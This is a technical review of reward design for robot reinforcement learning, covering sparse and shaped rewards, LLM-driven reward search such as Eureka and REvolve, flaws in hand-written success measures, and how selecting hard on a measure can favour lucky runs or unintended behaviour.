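Sarukkai and colleagues kept the success signal as the task reward and added a bonus for exploration. A language model writes a short function that estimates how far the task has progressed, for example from the distance between the hands and the handles of a cup. The system divides the estimate into about a thousand bins and counts how often the agent has visited each one. The bonus for a state is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the count for its bin, so by the hundredth visit it has fallen to a tenth of its original size. The bonus encourages the agent to reach unfamiliar levels of progress, and as it shrinks, the success signal increasingly determines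 what the agent learns.

This method reached an average success rate of 0.59 on the 20 two-handed tasks, slightly ahead of Eureka, with four training runs per task instead of 80. When Sarukkai and colleagues used the same progress estimates directly as a shaped reward, the average was 0.45. The clearest case was taking a cap off a bottle, where the exploration bonus reached 0.94 and the shaped reward 0.04. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the 0.45 comes from one run per task and the 0.59 from five, and the shaped reward did better on a few catching tasks. But it suggests that rough progress estimates can be more useful for exploration than as a goal. On the two-object throwing task, a single run of two billion steps reached 0.55.

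#### Sparse rewards can produce better final policies

Shaping also has a cost that shows up only at the end of training. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards for a simulated two-jointed arm that has to move its fingertip to a target:

- a *guiding* reward, which is 1 inside the target and otherwise the negative of the distance to it
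- a *contact* reward, which is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere
- a *minimum-time* reward, which is −1 at every step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops there.

The minimum-time reward is constant throughout an attempt, so the agent can learn only from how long each attempt took. It learned more slowly and less steadily than with the guiding reward. But its final policies, averaged over 30 runs, reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and about twice as fast in the hard one, and stayed there longer. In the hard version, they also scored better on the guiding reward than the policies trained on it. Only the minimum-time version required the agent to stop at the target, which agents trained on the other two rewards had trouble doing, so part of the gap may come from how Vasan and colleagues defined the end of an attempt.

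They also found that how often the untrained policy reaches the goal by chance is an early sign of whether sparse training will work. As a rule of thumb, they propose at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. Their algorithm learns from random batches of 256 past steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains a hit (256 × 10/20,000 ≈ 0.13). In the 20-step example, 20,000 steps amount to about 10,000 random attempts and 0.01 expected hits, a thousandth of the proposed minimum.

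The hit rate depends partly on the time limit the designer sets for each attempt. A longer limit gives the agent more time to reach the goal, but the agent can also waste that time stuck in a useless position. Vasan and colleagues therefore tune the limit. After choosing limits that gave enough hits, they trained four real robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward, and each learned its task within two to three hours.

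#### Learning from failed attempts

Vasan and colleagues describe *Hindsight experience replay*, a 2017 method that uses attempts that miss the goal by treating states the agent did reach as if they had been the goal. If an arm tries to push a block to one spot and leaves it at another, the attempt becomes a successful example of pushing a block to the second spot. The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about one goal can help with others. In the 20-step example, an attempt that fails after six steps would count as a success at completing the first six. Vasan and colleagues note that the method suits environments with many possible goals and is harder to apply when the agent learns from images.

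Goal-conditioned contrastive learning takes a similar approach without a hand-written reward. It trains a network to distinguish states that the agent went on to reach from states taken from other attempts. The policy then chooses actions for which the network scores the goal as a state the agent is likely to reach. Both methods need a goal that a designer can specify as a state, which is easy for a block's position but harder for "run with a natural gait".

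#### Starting closer to the goal

A simulator can also start an attempt in the middle of a task. If attempts at the 20-step task started at a random step, about one in 20 would succeed by chance, because some would have only one or two steps left. The agent would learn the last steps first, and could then learn earlier ones because reaching the last steps would lead to success.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to robot arms that insert, screw and assemble objects. They argue that adding more parallel simulations to standard training soon stops helping, because the agent keeps revisiting the same few situations. Their system, OmniReset, prepares four kinds of starting state in advance, with the gripper away from the object, close to it, already holding it, or in contact with it near the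 goal. Training draws starting states at random from all four. The designer specifies only which object should move, where it should end up and the robot's working area.

With enough parallel simulation, ordinary PPO learned long sequences of movement that nobody had scripted. To fit a drawer into a cabinet, for example, the policy repeatedly flipped the drawer over and then pushed it in, without gripping it. But the reward was not F alone. It also included terms for bringing the object closer to its goal and the gripper closer to the object, along with penalties for jerky or unsafe movement. Yin and colleagues used the same terms and weights for every task, so the result shows that varied starting states can replace task-specific shaping, but not that they can replace shaping altogether.

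*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) comes closer to training on F. In five of its six tasks, the task-specific reward is exactly the success condition used in evaluation, such as lifting a bottle to a height of 0.25 m or turning a light bulb more than one full turn. The sixth, placing a plate in a dish rack, adds a smaller reward for returning to the starting position. All six also include light penalties on joint speed and sudden changes of action. The method is meant to improve policies, so training presumably starts with a policy that has some skill and does not need to reach its first successes by chance.

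Eureka's pen-spinning demonstration also depended on a good starting point, even though it used a shaped reward. Ma and colleagues first trained the simulated hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it on the sequence of poses that make up a spin. A policy trained on the spin from scratch with the same reward could not complete one rotation.

#### Language models and checkable answers

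Yin and colleagues contrast robotics with language modelling, where simple reinforcement learning algorithms have brought large gains as developers added data and computation. Commonly, a language model writes many answers to a mathematics problem, and a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets no credit for good intermediate steps, but it can learn from this signal because it has already trained on a great deal of text and can solve some problems from the start. If it answers a problem correctly 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 answers will be correct, and training can make answers like that one more likely. If it never solves the problem, all 64 answers get 0 and it learns nothing. In the 20-step example, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time already picks the correct action about 86% of the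 time.

### The same problem in the outer loop

Reward search avoids training the policy on F by giving it a different reward. But the outer loop still learns from F, and F can be as uninformative there as it is for training the policy directly.

Suppose each candidate reward has a 5% chance of producing a policy with any success. Then all 16 candidates in a Eureka batch score zero with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. When this happens, a reward that taught the arm to grip the handle without pulling has the same score as one that taught it to wave in the air. The selection rule still picks one of the tied candidates, but the choice is arbitrary, and the language model then tries to improve that candidate.

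Smaller batches are more likely to score zero throughout. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) trained four candidates per round on tabletop tasks and eight on humanoid tasks. If each candidate again has a 5% chance of scoring above zero, all four would score zero 81% of the time, and all eight 66% of the time. Restarting the search helps because it adds more first-round candidates. Eureka's five independent runs produce 80, and the chance that all 80 score zero is 1.7%.

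The problem is worst when F is a yes-or-no test. An F that measures distance or speed can usually rank two policies even when neither comes close to doing the task.

#### Feedback when every score is zero

Eureka's rule of rewriting the whole reward when success stays near zero is sensible, because a score of zero doesn't show which parts to keep. But the next round then starts almost from scratch, so the search loses much of the benefit of iterating.

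The statistics for each reward component supply some of the information that F lacks. If the term for closeness to the handle rises during training while the term for opening the door stays flat, the language model can infer that the arm reaches the handle but does not pull it. These statistics guide the reward search in roughly the way a shaped reward guides the policy.

Eureka's average score fell by 28.6% when Ma and colleagues removed these statistics, and by more on the tasks with more complicated robots. For this comparison they averaged over independent runs instead of taking the best one. The drop may understate how much the statistics help on yes-or-no tasks, because F is a graded quantity on most of the Isaac Gym tasks and can guide the search even without the statistics. The experiment did not include the two-handed tasks, which have yes-or-no tests.

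Lee and colleagues argue that different failures can produce similar component statistics, in which case the language model cannot determine from them how to revise the reward. In their system, a model that can interpret images uses videos of each policy to score the policy's progress on each part of the task.

Gao and colleagues address the flat ranking directly. They observe that early rewards on complex tasks often score close to zero, so that F says little about which are promising. Their tree search chooses which reward to build on by computing, for each candidate:

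(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ × (exploration term + model's estimate)

Q summarises the F scores of the candidate and its descendants, and Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values so far. The exploration term favours candidates that the search has rarely visited. For the last term, the language model considers how an expert would do the task and estimates how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. When every score is zero, the first part cannot separate the candidates, so the choice depends on the part in brackets. The weight λ falls steadily during the search, which gives F more influence later, once the scores differ.

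Chang and colleagues describe a search that recovered after a first round with zero success. The task was to lift a pot with two hands. One reward from that round gave up to 0.5 per step for keeping the pot still, wherever it was. It also gave up to 2 per step for bringing the pot to the goal, but this term fell off so steeply that it gave only 0.10 at a distance of 0.3 (success requires less than 0.05). An agent that left the pot alone therefore received more reward than one that moved it a little way, although an agent that got it to the goal would have received the most.

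The search kept the failed rewards as examples, and a language model told to try something different rewrote the function. The new version gave 0.45 at the same distance, added a bonus for upward movement, and rewarded stillness only near the goal. A later round made further adjustments, and performance rose sharply. F was zero for every candidate in the first round, so it could not have guided these changes. The language model had to base them on the code, the training statistics and whatever it had already learned about lifting things.

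Another remedy is to start the search from a reward that already partly works. Ma and colleagues replaced the first round's winner with the benchmark's human-written reward on several two-handed tasks. The final rewards beat both the human reward and Eureka's usual result on every task they tried. This is like starting a policy partway through the task, but in the outer loop, and it requires someone to have already written a reasonable reward.

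### Choosing between F and a shaped reward

If F can be computed step by step, a designer can check whether it is likely to work as a reward by running the untrained policy for 20,000 steps and counting the successes. This takes seconds in a fast simulator and at most about half an hour on a typical real robot. If there are ten or more successes, training on F is worth trying first. It avoids the risk that shaping changes the best policy, and in the experiments by Vasan and colleagues it led to better final behaviour, although training took longer.

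If there are few or no successes, the designer can try to get more before writing a shaped reward. Starting from varied states requires a simulator that can set up any situation, and starting from an existing policy requires earlier training or demonstrations. Hindsight methods require a goal that the designer can describe as a state. Shaping is the usual choice when none of these is available, or when F is a single number that summarises many skills, like the ant's speed. It is also useful when shorter training time matters more than a small gain in final performance.

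Reward search is most useful between two extremes. If a policy can learn directly from F, the search is unnecessary computation. If F is a yes-or-no test and no candidate reward produces any success, the search cannot rank the candidates. A graded F makes search practical for more tasks because it can distinguish a policy that nearly works from one that does nothing. The design of F therefore affects how well the search can run as well as what it finds.

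## What hand-written success measures contain and who writes them

Ma and colleagues print all 29 of Eureka's fitness functions in an appendix, beside the task descriptions that the language model received. These success measures vary in form, and some do not match their task descriptions.

### The forms F takes in Eureka

The table sorts the 29 measures by form. Distances and angles are in the simulator's units, normally metres and radians.

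| Form | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20 (the cabinet and 19 of the two-handed tasks) | 1 if a position, distance or angle is past a set value, otherwise 0 |
| Partial credit | 1 (two hands push two blocks) | 1 if both distances to the goals are at most 0.1, and 0.5 if only the left one is |
| Count | 2 (a robot hand turns an object) | Number of target orientations reached in a row, each to within 0.1 |
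| Duration | 2 (a cart balances a pole, a table balances a ball) | How long the attempt lasts |
| Negative error | 2 (quadcopter, robot dog) | Minus the distance from a point, or minus the error in speed |
| Progress | 2 (ant, humanoid) | Distance gained since the previous step |

Some of the thresholds are easy to interpret. The cup task requires an orientation within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of the target, while the hands that turn an object must get it within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Other tests look like fragments of a reward function. The pen passes if five times the distance between cap and body exceeds 1.5, which means a distance above 0.3. One condition for stacking blocks is 50 × (0.05 − d) > 1, where d is a vertical distance, which simplifies to d < 0.03. The factors of 5 and 50 are unnecessary in a yes-or-no test, but shaped rewards normally use such factors to weight their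 terms, so the people who wrote these tests probably copied them from reward code.

Some tests add two quantities, so one can make up for the other. In the task where each hand throws an object to the other, the two objects' distances from their goals must total less than 0.06. An attempt passes if one object ends up 0.05 from its goal and the other 0.005, even though 0.05 would fail in the single-object tasks, where the limit is 0.03.

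The block-pushing measure scores an attempt 0.5 if the policy puts only the left block in place, and 0 if it puts only the right one in place. Ma and colleagues nevertheless call the measures for the two-handed tasks "uniformly binary" in the paper's main text. They report the average score as a success rate, but an average of 0.5 can come from either a policy that always places only the left block or one that places both blocks in half of its attempts and neither in the rest.

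The duration measures work without mentioning the pole or the ball because the simulator ends the attempt when the pole tips too far or the ball falls. The rule for ending an attempt is therefore in effect part of F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a version of the pole task in which an attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Raising the limit from 12 to 30 degrees would change what counts as balancing without any edit to the fitness function.

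The robot dog's measure is −(error in linear velocity + error in turning velocity). Adding the errors without coefficients is an implicit choice to weight them equally, so an error of 0.1 metres per second counts as much as one of 0.1 radians per second.

In the progress measure for the ant and the humanoid, the intermediate distances cancel over an attempt, so an ant gains nothing by running back and forth. The potentials in potential-based shaping cancel in the same way.

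### What separates F from a reward when both are dense

Of the 29 measures, 23 are sparse. The other six (the durations, errors and progress measures) can change at nearly every step, so how often F gives feedback cannot be what distinguishes it from a reward.

As far as the variable names show, all 29 measures concern the object to be moved or the motion of the robot as a whole. None includes the position of a finger or the effort in a joint. For lifting a pot with two hands, F depends only on whether the pot is within 0.05 of its goal. The benchmark's shaped reward for the same task also includes the distance from each hand to its handle. The learner needs help getting the hands to the handles, but the designer cares about that only because the pot cannot rise otherwise.

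This distinction is less clear in *REvolve*, a system that searches for rewards by keeping a whole population of candidates. To score some of its searches automatically, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, wrote fitness functions for three simulated tasks. The one for driving a car combines collisions, speed and position. A collision scores −1. Otherwise, as long as the car stays within broad limits on speed and position, the score is the average of a speed score and a distance score, each between 0 and 1:

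score = (speed score + distance score) / 2

The speed score is 1 between 8 and 11.5 m/s and falls to 0 at 4.5 and 15 m/s. (The printed formula has 10.5 as the upper end of the range, but the text and the list of settings have 11.5.) The distance score is 1 within half a metre of the intended path and falls to 0 at one metre. The table compares this measure with the reward that Hazra and colleagues used as their expert baseline.

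| | Fitness function | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Full marks from 8 to 11.5 m/s | Full marks from 9 to 10.5 m/s, with a penalty outside that range |
| Position | Full marks within 0.5 m of the path, none beyond 1 m | Falls smoothly with distance from the path |
| Collisions | −1 for a collision | A penalty for coming within 6 m of something ahead |
| Steering | Not included | A penalty for variation in the last four steering actions |

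The formulas look alike, but their weights serve different purposes. F gives speed and position equal weight, so a car driving at 10 m/s two metres off its path scores 0.5, the same as a car following the path perfectly at 4 m/s. Someone decided that these two faults are equally bad, and no experiment could show that decision to be wrong, because the experiments are judged by F.

The weights in the reward are settings for the learner, and experiments can show that they are wrong. Hazra and colleagues trained a policy on each of 17 combinations and kept the combination whose policy had the highest fitness F. Fitness ranged from 0.256 to 0.653. The best combination gave speed a weight of 0.98 and position only 0.44, although F counts the two equally. Choosing these weights did not require believing that speed was twice as important as position, because the choice depended only on how well the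 resulting car did on F.

The humanoid's fitness function is the robot's average forward speed over 1,000 steps if it stays up for all of them, and 0 if it falls earlier. A humanoid that runs fast and falls at step 999 scores 0, while one that creeps forward at 0.1 m/s without falling scores 0.1. This function would give a learner little guidance early in training, when every attempt ends in a fall. The expert's reward instead gives points at every step, with 15 for keeping the robot's height in a healthy range and 3.125 for each metre per second of forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Eureka's measure for its own humanoid has no explicit condition about falling, so it and the fitness function could rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

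In the third task, a robotic hand has to unlatch a door and pull it open within 400 steps. F is 0 for a failure. For a success it is

F = 75/70 − steps/700

which gives 1.0 for opening the door in 50 steps and 0.5 for taking all 400. Any success therefore beats any failure within a single attempt. Over many attempts the ranking is less obvious. If the scores are averaged, a policy that always succeeds at the last moment gets 0.5, and so does one that opens the door in 50 steps half the time and otherwise fails. Many people would prefer the reliable policy, but F ranks them equally. Like the driving measure, this one contains a judgement about trade-offs that is easy to overlook because it takes the form of two constants.

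### Where the measures and the task descriptions disagree

If the task description and F differ, the language model may write rewards for one goal while the search selects for another. Ma and colleagues' appendix lists the two in separate columns, and they differ in several cases.

**Pouring.** The task description is to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other and pour water, simulated as small balls, into the bucket. F is 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, regardless of where the balls are or how the kettle is tilted. A policy can therefore succeed by keeping a full kettle upright with its spout beside the bucket, and fail despite pouring every ball into the bucket from slightly higher up. A reward that gives credit for pouring has no advantage in this search over one that gives credit only for bringing the spout close, and it may do worse if tilting the kettle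 moves the spout away.

According to the description of the bottle cap task, the hands must cooperate so that the cap does not fall. F is 1 if a distance, presumably between the cap and the bottle, exceeds 0.03. A cap that has dropped to the floor also meets that condition.

The cup-swinging task is described as holding a cup with both hands and swinging it, but F tests only the cup's orientation at a given moment, with a tolerance of 45 degrees. If the task is to turn the cup by 180 degrees, as Ma and colleagues describe it elsewhere, a turn of 135 degrees passes.

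In one of the catching tasks, one hand throws a single object to the other, and F contains a single distance. However, the task's description is of two objects thrown at the same time. It matches, almost word for word, the description of another task that does have two objects and whose F has two distances. Eureka's language model therefore received the wrong description for the one-object task.

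The formulas for the four door tasks are harder to interpret because they use a variable called door_handle_dist. The benchmark's shaped reward for opening a door grows as the door's left and right handles move apart, so the variable is probably the gap between them, which is small when the door is closed.

| Task name | Task in the description | F is 1 if the gap is |
|---|---|---|
| Close inward | Open a closed door | below 0.5 |
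| Close outward | Open a closed door | below 0.5 |
| Open inward | Close an open door | above 0.5 |
| Open outward | Close an open door | below 0.5 |

The name and the description are opposites in every row. The formula agrees with the name for three of the tasks, and with the description only for "open outward". The benchmark describes its doors in pairs, using slashes to cover opening and closing in one sentence. It looks as though someone split each sentence and gave each task its partner's half.

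The appendix's formula for "open outward" may be a misprint, and only the released code can show which inequality was used to select the rewards. If the experiments used the printed formula and the door started closed, a policy that never touched the door would have scored 1. Scoring a robot that does nothing before starting the search would be a simple test for any fitness function.

#### Different measures for the same instruction

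Even where F and the description agree, two people can turn the same description into different measures. Cardenoso and Caarls kept Eureka's instruction for the cabinet task but needed their own metrics to rerun Eureka in a newer simulator and compare it with their method. They say they derived their threshold from the original task description, but it is 0.35 and Eureka's is 0.39, so a drawer that stops at 0.37 counts as open only under their measure.

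The two measures also differ in form. Eureka's is a yes-or-no test, while Cardenoso and Caarls calculate the share of steps on which the drawer is open far enough. In a 500-step attempt, a robot that opens the drawer at step 100 and keeps it open scores 0.8, while one that opens it at step 400 scores 0.2. Their measure therefore favors speed, which is not part of the instruction or Eureka's test.

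For pole balancing, they replaced duration with the pole's average squared angle. A pole that rocks from side to side within the permitted range for the whole attempt gets full marks for duration but poor marks for angle. Both are reasonable interpretations of keeping a pole upright, but the two papers' scores measure different things and shouldn't be compared as if they came from the same test.

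The driving task has a longer description but the same gap. The prompt that Hazra and colleagues wrote lists smooth driving as an aim, and the expert's reward has a term for it, but their automatic fitness function, F, does not. An automated search can therefore select a car that jerks its steering wheel from side to side, as long as it keeps to its speed and path. The aims also include a speed range of 9 to 10.5 m/s, but F gives full marks for a wider range.

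### Who supplies the measure

#### Benchmark authors

In most published reward searches, both F and the human-written reward came with the benchmark. So the researchers who designed the cabinet task also decided when an attempt ended, what counted as open and how to reward opening it. Writing F took them little work because every quantity they needed was already a variable in their program.

Some benchmarks come with F built in. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used reinforcement learning environments, publishes Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. Each task returns a flag that is 0 until the robot succeeds and 1 afterwards. A reward search can use this flag as F, so no one has to write code for it. Under the rules on Farama's *Evaluation* page, researchers should compare agents by success rate, not by the reward collected in training.

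Someone still had to define success as a number. Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door* documents the door-opening task that Hazra and colleagues used. The task is complete when the door touches its stopper, which the reward code represents as a hinge angle above 1.35 radians, or about 77 degrees. Anyone who uses the benchmark adopts that threshold along with the task.

#### Engineers with existing performance figures

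Some fields had performance measures long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to them. Casas and colleagues used three standard measures for their satellite network. *Goodput* is the amount of data that reaches its destination per second. *Delay* is the average time between a ground gateway producing a block of data and the block reaching its destination. *Path stretch* is the number of hops a packet takes divided by the smallest number possible, so the best possible value is 1.

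An engineer who has such figures still has to choose among them, but does not have to invent F. All three went into the feedback for the language models, but the rule for stopping the search used goodput alone. The choice affects which reward ranks best. In the 12-second test, the expert's reward led on goodput, while the reward written by Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower delay (85.1 milliseconds against 85.7), though that difference is well within the variation between runs. During the longer training phase, the reward written by GPT-5.4 had the highest goodput at most checkpoints but sent packets by longer routes.

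The target was the goodput achieved with the simulator's own expert-designed reward, so the people who wrote that reward unintentionally set the standard for success. A customer of the network might need more goodput, or might accept less in exchange for a shorter delay.

#### People who watch the policies

People can also supply F without writing a formula, by judging the trained policies themselves. In the main version of REvolve, evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. The system turns these choices into a number with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every policy starts at 1,500 points. Before a comparison between policies A and B, the method computes A's expected result:

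E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two policies have equal ratings, E is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 100 points above its opponent has an E of 0.64, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses.

Ten people judged 20 pairs each in every generation, or 1,400 judgements over the seven generations of a search. They also ticked boxes to show which aspects of the behaviour were good and which needed work, and the language model received those comments. This F can reflect qualities, such as smooth steering, that the automatic formula leaves out. But the ratings are relative, so a rating of 1,600 shows only that people preferred a car to the cars it was compared with, not that it drives safely. Ratings from two separate searches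 are not comparable unless somebody tests their policies directly against each other.

#### Users and experts together

The person who wants a behaviour is often not the person who writes the test for it. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes "make humanoids stand up" and an expert who writes code that returns 1 when the robot's torso is above a certain height. They point out that the two people's intentions may not match, which would give a reward search conflicting guidance.

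Their remedy is a step before the search begins. A language model receives the user's description, the expert's success code and the environment, and fills in a template with the robots and objects present, the goal state of each object, the starting conditions and what may happen after the goal is reached. The expanded description becomes the task for the reward search, and a reconciled success test replaces the original. The model that writes the rewards is a separate one and does not see the test. (If no success test exists, the first model writes one, using the test for another task in the same environment as an example.)

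This step addresses the right kind of problem, because Heng and colleagues tested it on two-handed tasks that include the four doors. However, the paper does not describe anyone asking the users what they meant. The model can detect that a description is about opening a door while the code tests for a closed one, but neither text shows which is correct. Only the user, or someone who knows what the task is for, can decide.

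Heng and colleagues found that this step alone improved results only marginally on the four tasks in their ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Those results are success rates, which measure how well policies do on a test, not whether the test has come closer to what the user wanted, so the benefit that matters most could be larger or smaller than the measured improvement. Mismatched descriptions may also do less harm than they seem to. Heng and colleagues report that Eureka scored 0.96 on "close outward", although the printed description for that task is to open a closed door. The environment code or the feedback from F presumably made up for the wrong description.

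### Why the same measures are hard to compute on a physical robot

Nearly all of these formulas use exact values from a simulator. The program that moves the kettle has to store the position of its spout, so computing the distance to the bucket takes one subtraction. With a physical kettle, someone has to estimate the position using cameras or attach markers to the objects, and the error must be much smaller than the threshold. For a catching task with a threshold of 0.03, an error of two or three centimetres is enough to make failures count as successes. The robot's own fingers also often hide the object from the camera just when its position needs to be measured.

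Some measures are hard to obtain even inside the simulator. Cardenoso and Caarls found that the newer release of Eureka computes progress for the ant and the humanoid from "potentials", an internal environment variable that the policy does not observe. To measure forward speed instead, they had to use other internal parts of the environment's code. These parts do not exist on a real robot, so an engineer would have to estimate forward speed from sensors or a tracking system in the room.

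How hard success is to measure outside a simulator depends on the quantity. Hazra and colleagues argue that a real car already has much of what a driving reward needs, since a speedometer gives its speed and an odometer the distance covered, and vision models can supply more. Their fitness function also uses the car's distance from its intended path. That score falls from full marks to zero between 0.5 and 1 metre, so the car's position must be measured to within a few tens of centimetres. The function also depends on whether the car collides with anything. A simulator can record a crash and restart the attempt, but nobody would let hundreds of half-trained real cars crash to rank their rewards.

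The number of attempts needed is another obstacle, because F is an average and a reliable average takes many attempts. Cardenoso and Caarls scored each final policy on 128 simulated copies of the robot running in parallel. If a physical attempt took one minute, including the time to put the objects back, 128 attempts would take more than two hours. Scoring Eureka's 400 candidates for one task that way would take about 36 days without a break, not counting training.

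Fewer attempts would save time but make the ranking unreliable. With ten attempts, the measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds 50% of the time has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a search could easily rank a policy that succeeds 40% of the time above one that succeeds 60%. With 128 attempts, the standard error is about 4 points. For these reasons, reward searches normally compute F in simulation, and researchers test only the finished policy on hardware, with far fewer attempts and often with a person judging the result.

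A physical set-up sometimes makes a better measure easy to get. For pouring, a kitchen scale under the bucket would show how much water was in the bucket, and that amount is closer to the task description than the position of the spout.

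## What happens when a search selects hard on a success measure

A few faults in a hand-written success measure F may do little harm when an engineer uses it to check one policy. They matter more in a reward search, which uses F to pick one winner from as many as 400 candidates. A candidate can win because its reward is good, because its training run was lucky, or because its policy scores highly on F without doing what the designer wanted. Retraining the policy can expose a lucky run, but not a mismatch between F and the intended behaviour, because that mismatch is present in every run.

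### Luck in the winning score

During the search, Eureka trains one policy for each candidate reward. The network's starting weights and the agent's exploration are random, so results vary from run to run, and a single run gives only a rough estimate of how good a reward is.

Suppose that all 16 candidates in a batch are equally good. Each would average a success rate of 0.60 over many training runs, and single runs scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10. One of them still has to win. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

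0.60 + 1.77 × 0.10 ≈ 0.78

although its true success rate is still 0.60. The inflation grows with the number of candidates. The best of the 80 in a full Eureka run would score about 0.84, and the best of all 400 for a task about 0.90.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is genuine. If the true success rates also have a standard deviation of 0.10 around 0.60, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14 (√(0.10² + 0.10²)), and the winner of 16 scores about 0.85. Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread, so half of the lead is real and the winner's true rate is about 0.73. Without noise, the winner's true rate would be about 0.78. Noise therefore makes the winner look better than it is and also lowers the true quality of the candidate selected, because a lucky candidate sometimes beats the best one.

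Ma and colleagues correct the inflated score by training with the final reward in five fresh runs. These runs played no part in the selection, so they are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. In the example with equal candidates, they would average 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.045 (0.10/√5). But fresh runs cannot recover a better candidate that the search has already discarded, and a mediocre reward with a lucky run can become the starting point for the next 16 candidates.

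Training each candidate several times would reduce this problem but take more computation. With three runs per candidate, the winner's true rate in the example rises from 0.73 to 0.75. The same computation would cover 48 candidates with one run each, and the winner would then have a true rate of about 0.76. Judging each candidate on one run is therefore reasonable, but it makes the fresh runs at the end more important, because the winner of 48 would appear to score 0.92.

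The fresh runs may not remove all the luck, because each run is scored at the best of its ten checkpoints. This applies to every reward, but taking the maximum helps a reward more when its score fluctuates more. On the two-handed tasks, the training curves for Eureka's rewards were less smooth on average than those for the human rewards. Ma and colleagues also report the best of their five searches per task. If they picked that search by its fresh runs, the reported figure would again be too high, by about 0.05 in the example. Picking it by its score during the search would avoid this problem.

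### How a search exploits F

A policy can exploit the reward it trains on, like the arm that holds the cabinet handle and never pulls. F detects this because the door stays shut and the candidate scores 0. But the loop has no check for a candidate whose policy scores well on F in a way the designer did not intend.

The next table compares four candidate rewards for a running humanoid, using invented figures. F is the robot's average speed, and the last column is a mark from a designer who wants the robot to run steadily.

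| Candidate | What the trained policy does | F (metres per second) | Designer's mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shuffles forward | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | Runs, with an occasional stumble | 5.0 | 6 |
| C | Runs upright and steadily | 5.5 | 9 |
| D | Throws itself forward with flailing arms | 7.5 | 2 |

The search selects D. Five fresh runs would give about 7.5 again, because the speed is real. F also ranks A, B and C in the same order as the designer, so anyone who had tested it on those three would have concluded that it worked. A measure can guide a search well through its early rounds and mislead it at the end, when the candidates include behaviour that the measure's author never considered.

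A search can select an exploit that the language model produced by chance. Suppose one candidate in 100 produces a policy like D. The chance of at least one such candidate is 15% in a batch of 16, 55% in a run of 80, and 98% in 400 candidates. The selection rule picks such a candidate whenever one appears, and the search then prompts the model to improve on it. A larger search is therefore more likely to find something useful, but also more likely to find an exploit.

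### Running fast and running well

Eureka's humanoid is a realistic example because its F counts only forward progress. In one exchange that Ma and colleagues published, F climbed from about zero to a maximum of 3.79 while a policy trained on the second round's reward. At the end of training, the average attempt still lasted only 136 steps, presumably because the robot then fell. Hazra and colleagues' humanoid measure gives nothing for an attempt that ends in a fall, so it would have scored most of these attempts at 0. This was an intermediate candidate, and the final policies may have stayed up longer, but selecting on Eureka's F favored that only weakly.

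Ma and colleagues write that F may not fully match human intent, and they tested this on the humanoid. They ran a second version of the search in which a person watched the policy and typed comments in everyday language, which replaced the automatic training summary. The model wrote one reward per round, so there was no batch to select from using F. They then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid from this version and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary search. The students had varying familiarity with reinforcement learning and no part in the research.

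Fifteen of the 20 viewers preferred the humanoid that a person had steered, and five preferred the one selected using F. According to an earlier version of the paper, the preferred humanoid was about a quarter slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 against 7.53. If viewers had no preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 4% of the time.

The task description asked the humanoid to run "as fast as possible", and by that standard the faster robot was better. F matched the description, but both left out something most viewers cared about. The study compares only one pair of policies, though, and the steered version was not selected for speed and also had comments asking for a more stable gait. An ordinary search with the same request added to its task description would have shown how much of the difference came from selection.

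### Selecting by human judgement instead

In a larger comparison, Hazra and colleagues ran two versions each of REvolve and an adapted Eureka on their driving, humanoid and door tasks. In the automatic versions, the hand-written fitness function ranked the candidates and the language model received training statistics. In the human-guided versions, people watched videos, ranked the candidates and gave comments.

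They then scored the best policies with the hand-written fitness function and with Elo ratings. The ratings, shown in the table, are based on the choices of people who compared videos of the policies and had not taken part in the searches.

| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human-guided | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
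| Eureka, human-guided | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert's reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

For both methods, viewers rated the human-guided version higher on every task. With REvolve, the gap is 46 to 72 Elo points, which implies that a viewer would choose the human-guided policy over the automatic one about 57% to 60% of the time. With Eureka, the range is about 61% to 67%.

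These results are less clear evidence of exploitation. If the automatic searches had exploited the fitness function they used for selection, their policies should have scored higher on it than the human-guided policies and done worse with the viewers. They did worse on both, so the human-guided policies were probably better overall.

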